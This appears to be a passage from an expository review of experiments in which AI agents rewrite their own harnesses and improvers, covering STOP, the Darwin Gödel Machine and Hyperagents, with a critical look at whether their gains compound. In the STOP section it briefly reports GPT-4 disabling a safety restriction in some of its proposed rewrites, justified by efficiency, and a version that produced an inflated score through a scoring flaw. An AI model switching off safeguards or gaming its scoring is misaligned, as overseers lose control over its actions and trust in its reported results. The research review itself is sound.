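*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. It tested nine models from 2025 on six benchmarks. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, debated, or combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

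On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the effect varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, a crafting game, agents working separately lowered the score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%.

Records of the runs show why. A question about a merger divides naturally, with one agent reading the news, another the company's filings and a third looking at operations. A single agent making a stone wall in the game looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though every agent could already see the inventory. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

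Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, which would mean that the benefit of teams fades as models improve. But the threshold comes from a regression term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and they downgraded that term to a "directional pattern" after accounting for having only six benchmarks. The related term that remained significant shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. There is also an exception among the benchmarks. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, already above the threshold, yet a debating team scored 66.4%.

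The budgets averaged only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which left little for each member of a team. A different design may also allow larger teams. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's performance kept improving as agents were added, up to 128, when the agents published their findings in a shared datastore. The paper attributes the diminishing returns of other designs to agents reading an unlimited number of messages.

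Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents, half using Claude Sonnet and half the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, on 55 bug-fixing tasks. A majority vote failed on 23 tasks, or 42%, although the average agent failed on 36%. If the agents had failed independently at that average rate, the vote would have failed on about 4 tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so no real group of agents would do that well.

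Mixing models made the result worse. A vote needs more than half of the agents to be right, so the group failed any task that all 15 Haiku agents failed, even if every Sonnet agent solved it. A perfect judge could have picked the Sonnet answers, but by the theorem on choosing among agents, it could not have exceeded the best agent's ceiling. No one has tested in this setup whether models from different companies fail on sufficiently different tasks.

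### More rounds of revision

In the same experiment, each agent had up to four rounds to fix a bug. The table shows how much each round after the first raised the average of the best scores so far, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

For Sonnet, each gain is about 0.43 times the one before. If that ratio held, all further rounds together would add only about 0.02. Haiku's last two gains are nearly equal, so its three gains don't follow a steady ratio.

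Part of the decline comes from the tasks rather than the agent. Agents stopped once they solved a task, and each solved task counted as zero gain from then on. Of 275 Sonnet runs, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49, and the remaining bugs were presumably harder. A test in which agents kept revising their work on every task, including the solved ones, would avoid these automatic zeros.

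Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The amount of code changed shrank by a factor of about 0.77 from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. It also shrank, by a factor of about 0.86, in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools. People also make their large changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern doesn't show that a fixed model or a fixed harness caused the slowdown. Lines changed are also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines.

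### Harnesses and extra computation

A harness can also affect how much an agent gains from a larger token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in March 2026, measured success on cybersecurity tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens.

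AISI gave the agents a compaction tool so that they could use these budgets. Part of the apparent gain from computation is therefore due to the harness, and AISI couldn't say how much. In Shah and Kathrotia's bare harness, by contrast, the context overflowed and extra attempts didn't help.

Larger budgets help most when the agent can check its work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%, whereas on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score stopped rising before its usual budget ran out. A programming agent can run its code, see the error and try again. Checking and computation then reinforce each other, because the agent needs budget to retry after a failed check and needs checks to tell which attempt worked.

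Newer models also gained more from the same increase in token budget. With 2.5 million tokens, the latest models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take humans about 2 hours with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

These returns still diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how often an agent's solution with a larger budget beats its solution with a smaller one. A useful baseline is to restart from scratch many times and keep the best try. Ten tries beat a single try ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, and the odds are the same for every further tenfold increase. The four agent systems in the study kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gain per tenfold increase peaked and then declined.

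*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed group, measured progress over 12-hour runs on 134 tasks, including research, programming and games. Individual runs advanced in jumps, but each model's average over all tasks closely followed a "log-sigmoid" curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score after time *t*, *S*_max is the ceiling, *t*_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A curve with a ceiling of about 54, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1 fits these scores. On that curve, another twelve hours would add less than two points.

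The ByteDance group derives the curve from a simple model of learning. If *x* is the share of the ceiling reached so far, then

d*x*/d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

The factor *x* means that solved parts of a task help with the others, which is a kind of compounding within a single task. The factor 1 − *x* means that fewer parts remain. But the equation describes growth in the logarithm of time, so each step requires multiplying the time spent. When β is 1 or less, progress per hour slows from the start. The data don't confirm this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well.

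Two of the group's experiments with Opus 4.8 show whether a change to the harness makes extra time more useful. The first compared one continuous 12-hour run with six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. The two procedures are identical for the first two hours, so the whole gap comes from the later hours, when the continuous agent got more from the extra time because it could build on its earlier files and feedback.

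The second experiment raised the context limit from 200,000 to 1 million tokens. This added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The improvement did not grow with time, as it should have if the longer context had made extra time more productive, so it looks more like a one-time gain.

The group also compared successive models on 18 tasks where all of them started with similar scores. From September 2025 to April 2026, the average gain in the first two hours doubled about every three months. The GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so newer models appear to get more out of the same kinds of harness, at least on long tasks with plenty of feedback. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models make the harness redundant, but the faster learning came with new models, so it isn't evidence that harness improvements compound. The doubling also can't continue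 for long, because scores are capped at 100.

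## Experiments in which AI rewrites its own harness

To find out whether harness improvements compound, researchers keep the model frozen and let an AI make the improvements. This process is harness evolution, an automatic loop in which the AI proposes changes to a harness, tests them and keeps those that score better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe a typical loop in six steps:

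1. Run the model in its current harness on a set of practice tasks and save a transcript of each attempt.
2. Group the failures by what the grader rejected and what the agent did to cause it. Two runs that both end without an output file belong in different groups if one agent got stuck exploring and the other deleted the file.
3. Give the same model the largest groups, the parts of the harness it may change and a summary of earlier edits, and ask for several small edits, each aimed at a different weakness.
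4. Run every edited harness on the practice tasks and on a second set of tasks whose transcripts the model never sees.
5. Keep an edit if it solves more tasks in at least one set and no fewer in the other.
6. Merge the edits that passed and start again from the new harness.

The model could change instructions, tools, helper agents and rules for interrupting a run, but not the loop itself. The starting harness had a short prompt, a command line and simple file tools. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on the second set of tasks, before and after the model's changes. AppWorld tasks involve several simulated phone and web applications.

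| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The final edits were simple. For MiniMax on Terminal-Bench, one added an instruction to create a first version of the required file early, one corrected the format for images, and one interrupted the agent after 50 tool calls with an instruction to choose the smallest remaining step. On one task, Qwen had written the required script, run into errors while editing it, and then deleted it. In the new harness, a failed tool call triggers a reminder to create whatever file is missing, and Qwen rebuilt the script and tested it.

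*BOXBOX* (2026) applies a similar loop to making software run faster and lists edits of the same kind. One replaced a crash with a call that recovers the session. Another added an instruction for the agent to alternate measurements of the old and new versions whenever an apparent speed-up was close to the noise.

The Terminal-Bench gains are less certain than they look, because the second set had only 21 tasks with two attempts at each. The three models gained nine, six and six successes out of 42. Results on those tasks also helped decide which edits to keep, so the tasks were not strictly held out. If scores vary from run to run, an edit that has no effect has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing step 5, because each of the two scores is about as likely to rise as to fall. The AppWorld gains are too large to be explained by this kind of luck, but the starting harness was very plain,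 as in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment.

### Improving the harness and improving the improver

When an AI repeatedly rewrites its own harness, the gains compound only if the improver (the model plus the instructions and tools it uses to propose changes) also gets better.

In several systems, the agent that improves the harness can't change how it works itself. Meta-Harness, another system from 2026, uses a separate coding agent as its improver. According to *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this agent can read the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier candidate before it writes a new harness, which gives it much more evidence than a summary of failures would. But the improver is typically stronger than the agent whose harness it edits, and its edits improve only that agent's harness.

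Lee and colleagues' own system has the same limit, despite its name. Their harness is a written plan that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what they pass to each other. After each attempt at a task, one model compares the result with the previous one, and another revises the plan using the history of these comparisons. Each round needs one run of the agents and one comparison, whereas a search over many candidates needs a run for each candidate. On 30 machine-learning research tasks, Claude models at a high reasoning setting needed only a few rounds to beat the same models at still higher settings. With Opus 4.8, this cost up to 60% less than one of those higher settings.

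The instructions for revising the plan stay the same throughout, so the improver does not change. The measurements also can't show whether later rounds help more or less than earlier ones, because the judge only picks a winner and doesn't rate how much better it is.

*Self-Harness* is harder to classify. The model proposes edits while running in its current harness, so an edit could in principle make it better at proposing later ones. But an edit such as a rule about creating output files early is unlikely to help it much with diagnosing failures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the final harness produces better edits than the original.

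For these systems, the earlier test for compounding compares an evolved improver with the original, using the same frozen model and the same budget in money or tokens. Both should start from the same harness, one that neither has worked on before. Otherwise the evolved improver starts from a harness whose easy faults it has already fixed, while the original starts from one that still has them. A larger gain for the evolved improver would show one round of compounding. To show acceleration, the next improver would have to beat the evolved one by at least as much as the evolved one beat the original.

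### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023), the first well-known experiment of this kind with a language model, comes close to that design. The researchers wrote a short program that prompts GPT-4 for several better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the program its own code to improve. They scored each version of the program by the average quality of the solutions it produced for another task.

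In mathematical terms, improver *I*_*t* is the result of running the previous improver on itself:

*I*_*t* = *I*_(*t*−1)(*û*, *I*_(*t*−1), *L*)

Here *L* is the frozen language model and *û* is the improver's score. GPT-4 could change any part of the improver. It wrote versions that kept a list of the best candidates and built on them, others that improved one function at a time, and others that took fewer risks as their budget ran down.

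In the practice task, a program had to predict a label computed from a hidden subset of ten bits, after learning from examples in which some labels were wrong. Averaged over five runs, performance on new instances of the task rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then compared a strong improver from the fourth round with the original on five unseen tasks, giving both the same starting solutions.

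| New task | Starting solution | After original improver | After evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Logic problem (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The evolved improver beat the original every time from the same new starting points, but it is unclear whether the two used the same amount of compute. The original requests one batch of candidates and stops, while an evolved improver that the paper prints in full requests more as its budget allows. Repeating the search alone helps a little on the bit puzzle, where a handwritten improver that did so scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the original.

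These tasks also measure skill at improving short programs, which may differ from skill at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on other tasks need not be better at rewriting itself. To test whether it is, they would have had to give both improvers a third, unfamiliar improver to work on.

The loop also needed a capable model. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and average performance fell as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of these changes did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code.

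Some of the apparent gains were false. One version returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed rewrites, with comments citing reasons such as efficiency.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The next system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), replaced the short improver with a working coding agent. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof and tested each change on a benchmark instead. Because fixing bugs and editing one's own code are both programming, they expected an agent that got better at fixing bugs to also get better at editing itself.

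The agent could change all of its own code, including its tools and the order in which it worked. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed procedure picked an earlier agent, OpenAI's o1 read its failures and suggested a feature, and the agent added that feature to its own code. The system kept every new version that could still edit code, even if its score had dropped. It chose agents to modify with a weight of

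*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10. An untried agent that solves 30% gets 0.12, so the search slightly prefers it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and also powered the agent on SWE-bench Verified, where the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agent used o3-mini and its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes let the agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and pick the best.

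The SWE-bench score rose in jumps. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, did worse than the agents they came from. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

To see how much self-improvement contributed, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran versions of the system with one part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
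| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With an improver that never changed, agents gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 in the full system, where the improver evolved. The fixed improver's progress came early and then tapered off, as one would expect when easy faults run out. The evolving improver may have added the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made every change, so the evolved agents broke this ability less often.

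The comparison is inconclusive for two reasons. A SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. The two improvers also soon worked on different agents, because each built on its own earlier results. Always modifying the best agent, while still letting the improver evolve, lowered the score by about as much as freezing the improver did, so the way the search explored mattered about as much as the recursion.

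The gains carried over unevenly to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point with either Claude model, both of which already scored above 30% in the starting harness.

Later work questioned the assumption that a better programmer is a better improver. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports that this rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the eventual success of an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. If an agent's own score is such a poor predictor of its descendants' success, rising scores are weak evidence that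 the improver is getting better.

Zhou also describes a similar system called SICA, which rewrote its own code for 15 rounds and went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems. On hard mathematics and science questions, it stayed at about 76%, while the same model without a harness scored 87%. Those questions didn't involve files, so better file tools didn't help, and the harness may have interrupted the model's reasoning.

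### Rewriting the rules of the search

Zhou's own system separates the improver from the agent. One frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games in a task harness and rewrites that harness between rounds. At a third level, it also rewrites the strategy for finding better harnesses, such as which earlier version to start from and how many candidates to keep. The code that runs this third level stays fixed. Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning while it played, so that any improvement had to come from the harness.

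Each search had five rounds. These are the average percentages of each game completed.

| Game | Original harness | Harness evolved, search strategy fixed | Both evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NetHack (NLE) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The gain averaged 22.5 points over the five games. Of that, 14.2 points, or about three-fifths, came with the search strategy fixed, which is close to the fixed improver's share in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The other 8.3 points may overstate the value of changing the strategy, because the version that could change it had up to 50 extra steps per round on top of the usual 80. The two versions differ most on TextWorld, where Zhou's list of settings shows the third level as switched off, contradicting the results.

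On three groups of puzzles with held-out tasks, evolving the strategy made almost no difference. The scores with and without it were 98% and 100% on the first group, 100% and 96% on the second, and 36% and 34% on the third. The first two groups left almost no room for improvement.

Zhou found that the first round usually brought the largest gain. On Crafter, the development score rose from 0.17 to 0.58 by the fourth round and fell in the fifth. The early edits gave the model information that the original harness had left out, such as its inventory and which items it could make, and the amount of such information left to add was limited. On the hardest group of puzzles, however, the best development score rose in equal steps, from 0.22 to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.56. Improvement on NetHack was limited for a different reason. The model almost never made progress in the game, so the search had no successes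 to learn from.

### The closest test of compounding

The strongest evidence comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The earlier system used a fixed procedure, suited only to programming, to decide what to improve. *Hyperagents* combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program that can rewrite both. Agent selection and grading stayed fixed in the main experiments.

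This system first ran for 100 rounds on two jobs. One was predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and the other was designing the reward signal that trains a simulated robot. On held-out tasks, the prediction score rose from 0 to 0.71 and the robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the original improver made every change, the prediction score was still 0 at the end and the robot score reached only 0.21.

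The improver had acquired tools of its own, which it used to record every version's score, calculate whether recent versions were doing better than older ones, and keep notes for later rounds. In one note, it recorded that a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and planned a correction.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the evolved improvers in a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver, so that it could change the grading agent but not itself, and ran it for 50 rounds. They ran each combination of improver and starting agent five times. The table gives the median improvement in accuracy on held-out tasks.

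| Improver | Agent it starts from | Improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Original | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows are almost exactly the comparison needed to demonstrate compounding. The two improvers use the same frozen model and start from the same agent on a job new to both, but only the evolved improver makes progress. Moving the evolved task agent alone did little, so what transferred was skill at improving agents.

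The result is less dramatic than a jump from 0 to 0.62 suggests. The original grading agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so fixing the format alone would have raised the score to whatever the model could already achieve. Agents that failed a first test on ten tasks were also counted as failing all the rest, so an improver that was close to producing a working agent still scored zero. The researchers had selected the evolved improvers by how much their descendants had improved, although only on the earlier jobs. Each improver ran for 50 rounds, but one that consults notes and records may use more computation per round.

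An agent that already works would be a fairer starting point. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave an evolved improver a working grader designed by people, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. But they did not give the same grader to the original improver, so nobody knows how much of the four-point gain depended on the improver's evolution.

The advantage also faded in a longer run. When both improvers could rewrite themselves for 200 rounds on the new job, the one with earlier experience reached 0.64 and the one without it reached 0.61, a difference well within chance. The head start saved time but did not clearly lead to a better agent. If gains had been accelerating, the experienced improver should have pulled further ahead, unless both were close to the limit of what the model could do. Such a limit is plausible, because the human-designed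 grader scored 0.67 on the same tasks.

The experiment therefore shows one round of improvement building on another under conditions that favored compounding, and no sign of a second round. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues similarly write that their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Do better models make better improvers?

For a feedback loop to grow, a more capable agent should propose better edits, and those edits should help it about as much as earlier ones did. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these two conditions separately by using one model to propose edits and another to do the tasks. The first model edited skills, and on one benchmark it also edited prompts and stored memories.

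Stronger models showed no sign of proposing better edits. Seven models each served as the improver for the same three agents, and the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for edits by Claude Opus 4.6. On one task that involved processing a stream of data, the two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill enabled Opus to solve the task.

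"Flat" here means only that there was no trend; the improvers may still have differed. A gap of 3.1 points is small compared with the differences between agents but large compared with the gains, many of which were only a few points. Qwen3-235B was the best improver on SWE-bench Verified, adding 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, where it added 0.6. Such reversals may be mostly noise. The scoring also hid part of any difference between improvers, because each task was scored using the harness as it stood when the task came up, and the harness had hardly been edited when the first tasks ran.

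A model probably needs a minimum level of ability to improve its own harness, since GPT-3.5 made its own worse in STOP. Even the smallest of the seven models in Lin and colleagues' study is much newer than GPT-3.5, so all seven may be above that level.

For the second link, Lin and colleagues measured each agent's largest gain from edits by any of three improvers. The "failures eliminated" columns are calculated from their figures.

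| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified: start | Gain in points | Failures eliminated | MCP-Atlas: start | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% | 3.6% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% | 25.0% | 4.3 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% | 28.0% | 7.0 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% | 42.4% | 3.6 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% | 54.0% | 3.2 | 7% |
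| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% | 61.0% | 3.6 | 9% |

On SWE-bench, mid-strength models gained most on either measure. The weakest model had the most room to improve but often didn't use what the improver had written. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus, and when it did, it rarely followed the instructions to the end. The strongest models had fewer failures left to fix. On MCP-Atlas, the mid-strength models' advantage nearly disappears when gains are measured by the share of failures eliminated, which was 9% for Opus and 10% for GPT-OSS, so the drop in gains for strong models may depend on the benchmark.

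If these findings hold generally, they weaken the case for a self-sustaining loop. A gain that leaves the agent no better at proposing edits adds nothing to the feedback in Burtsev's model, so the agent keeps fixing faults with the same skill while fewer faults remain. An initially weak AI model might improve faster for a while as it learns to follow its harness, then more slowly as it gets stronger.

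The evolved improver in *Hyperagents* was far better than the original, which seems to contradict this. But Lin and colleagues varied the improver's model and kept the instructions the same, while *Hyperagents* kept the model the same and let the improver's instructions and tools change. Keeping good records of 50 earlier experiments may matter more than using a more capable model to write each edit, and those records would matter more in a long search than in one short revision.

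A better improver could also help by wasting fewer tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing probably accounted for much of the $22,000. An improver that could tell in advance which edits were worth testing would therefore speed up such a loop considerably, whereas using a small, cheap model to write equally good edits wouldn't help much.

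## Tests on new tasks and at equal cost

An automatic loop that edits a harness runs the agent hundreds of times, which makes the final score easy to overrate. The loop can overfit, picking a harness that suits the practice tasks but works no better in general. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and an AI proposes 20 edits that have no effect. With the best-scoring edit, the agent will still solve about 26 tasks by luck, but it will solve only about 20 of 40 new tasks. An edit can also fit the practice tasks directly, for instance by adding the answer to one of them to the prompt. Testing the finished harness on held-out tasks guards against much of this overfitting.

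The other danger is that the gain comes only from the loop's extra attempts. An agent that works through the same tasks in five rounds gets five chances at each. If a task counts as solved when the agent solves it in any round, the score rises even if the harness never improves. To check for this, researchers have to give the original harness the same number of attempts.

### Harness evolution against plain repetition

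Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made both checks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected edition of the command-line benchmark, and started from a harness with a single tool, the command line. They then spent a budget of five attempts per task in four ways:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the same harness and picks one.
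- Sequential refinement has each new attempt build on a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution attempts every task once, lets the model revise the harness that all the tasks share, and repeats.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

In the first experiment, the agents never learned whether an attempt had passed, so they had to judge their own work. The scores are percentages of the 89 tasks, averaged over two runs.

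| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Five rounds of evolution left the average score slightly below the original harness's, while five plain attempts raised it by four points. GPT-5.4 scored almost six points lower after evolution, so a model that revises a harness on its own judgment may make it worse.

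Wang and colleagues then let the agents see the test results. Five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once. Five successive versions of the evolving harness, each tried once, solved 79.0% at least once. Changing the harness between attempts therefore solved no more tasks than retrying with the original. A single attempt with the best evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original.

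Wang and colleagues also compare that 69.7% with the 82.0% for parallel sampling, but the comparison unfairly favors sampling. Reaching 82.0% requires running the official tests on all five attempts and keeping one that passes, and a user with an unsolved problem rarely has such tests. The two-point gain from a single attempt is closer to what a user would notice.

Doubling the number of attempts to ten changed little in a test that used only Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with the original harness solved 88.7% of the tasks at least once, compared with 86.5% for ten versions of the evolving harness. The evolved harness reached 73.6% in a single attempt.

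The one-time expense of evolving a harness could be justified if the improved harness helped with every later task. To look for gains on new tasks, Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6 went from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% both before and after.

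This result is stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. Each model attempted the 34 tasks only twice per harness, so Opus's improvement is about one extra success in 68 attempts, and chance could hide a true gain of several points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing among five harnesses. Even so, the result is far below the 21-point gain that *Self-Harness* reported for MiniMax M2.5 on an earlier edition of the benchmark.

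The models made sensible edits during evolution. They added rules about creating the required files early, reminders when turns were running out, and checks that stopped an agent from finishing without verifying its work. Similar edits had helped in *Self-Harness*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may already do most of these things unprompted, which would leave the edits little to fix.

When the models revised a harness for a single task, they mostly wrote down facts about that task. For a task that involved counting a dataset's tokens, the new prompt specified how to split the text and described the dataset's columns. For another, it named the exact version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues point out that a competent agent can rediscover such facts within one attempt. Recording them saves time, but it rarely helps when an agent fails because the reasoning is hard.

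### Harnesses that adapt to a game

The same study found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of available actions, but not the rules or the goal. Its score on each completed level is a human baseline's number of actions divided by its own, squared and capped slightly above 1. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first three scores about 29% if it takes as many actions as the human on each, and about 7% if it takes twice as many.

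Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a harness built for these games, with its memory turned off. They compared this fixed version with versions that could change during play.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent keeps notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent also writes skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

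With Opus, the fully adaptable harness beat the fixed one on 19 of the 25 public games and did worse on four, a pattern too consistent to be luck. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 130 times. With only notes, Terra took 1,415 actions on one game and never got past the second of six levels, mainly because it had trouble reading the screen accurately. When it could write tools, it wrote one that matched the symbols on the screen pixel by pixel, and it won the game in 256 actions. By contrast, Mak and colleagues found that self-written tools didn't help with office work, possibly because agents have fewer chances to reuse tools in an office task than in a game.

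Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with Terminal-Bench. Agents already solve most Terminal-Bench tasks, and their remaining failures may come from the model. A command line and a short prompt are enough for most of those tasks, so the rest of the harness matters little. Developers may also have trained recent models on similar problems. The games left far more room for improvement, required agents to learn unfamiliar rules, and gave detailed feedback throughout. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

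The two results also measure different things. In the games, each harness adapted to the game it was scored on, and Wang and colleagues did not look for one harness that works across games. The tools helped with later levels of the same game, so the agent did reuse what it had learned, but a tool for matching one game's symbols may be useless in the next. The agent improved while doing the task, as frozen models did by storing lessons in *Learning on the Job*. That is little evidence of whether it will start its next task any better.

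"Equal budget" here means a limit of 2,000 game actions. Thinking and running tools didn't count toward the limit, so the adaptable harness may have used more computation. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on five long games from *EdgeBench*, this time with a limit of 12 hours each. The agents started in Claude Code or Codex, and the harness changed at regular intervals. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains were much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3.

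Harness evolution has also beaten repeated sampling on a task other than games. In *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), an evolved harness for generating images scored well above repeated sampling with a similar number of model calls. Wang's team write in a comment on Hugging Face that they don't regard harness evolution as ineffective, but think it needs fair baselines and benchmarks on which the harness matters.

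### Near-perfect scores on public games

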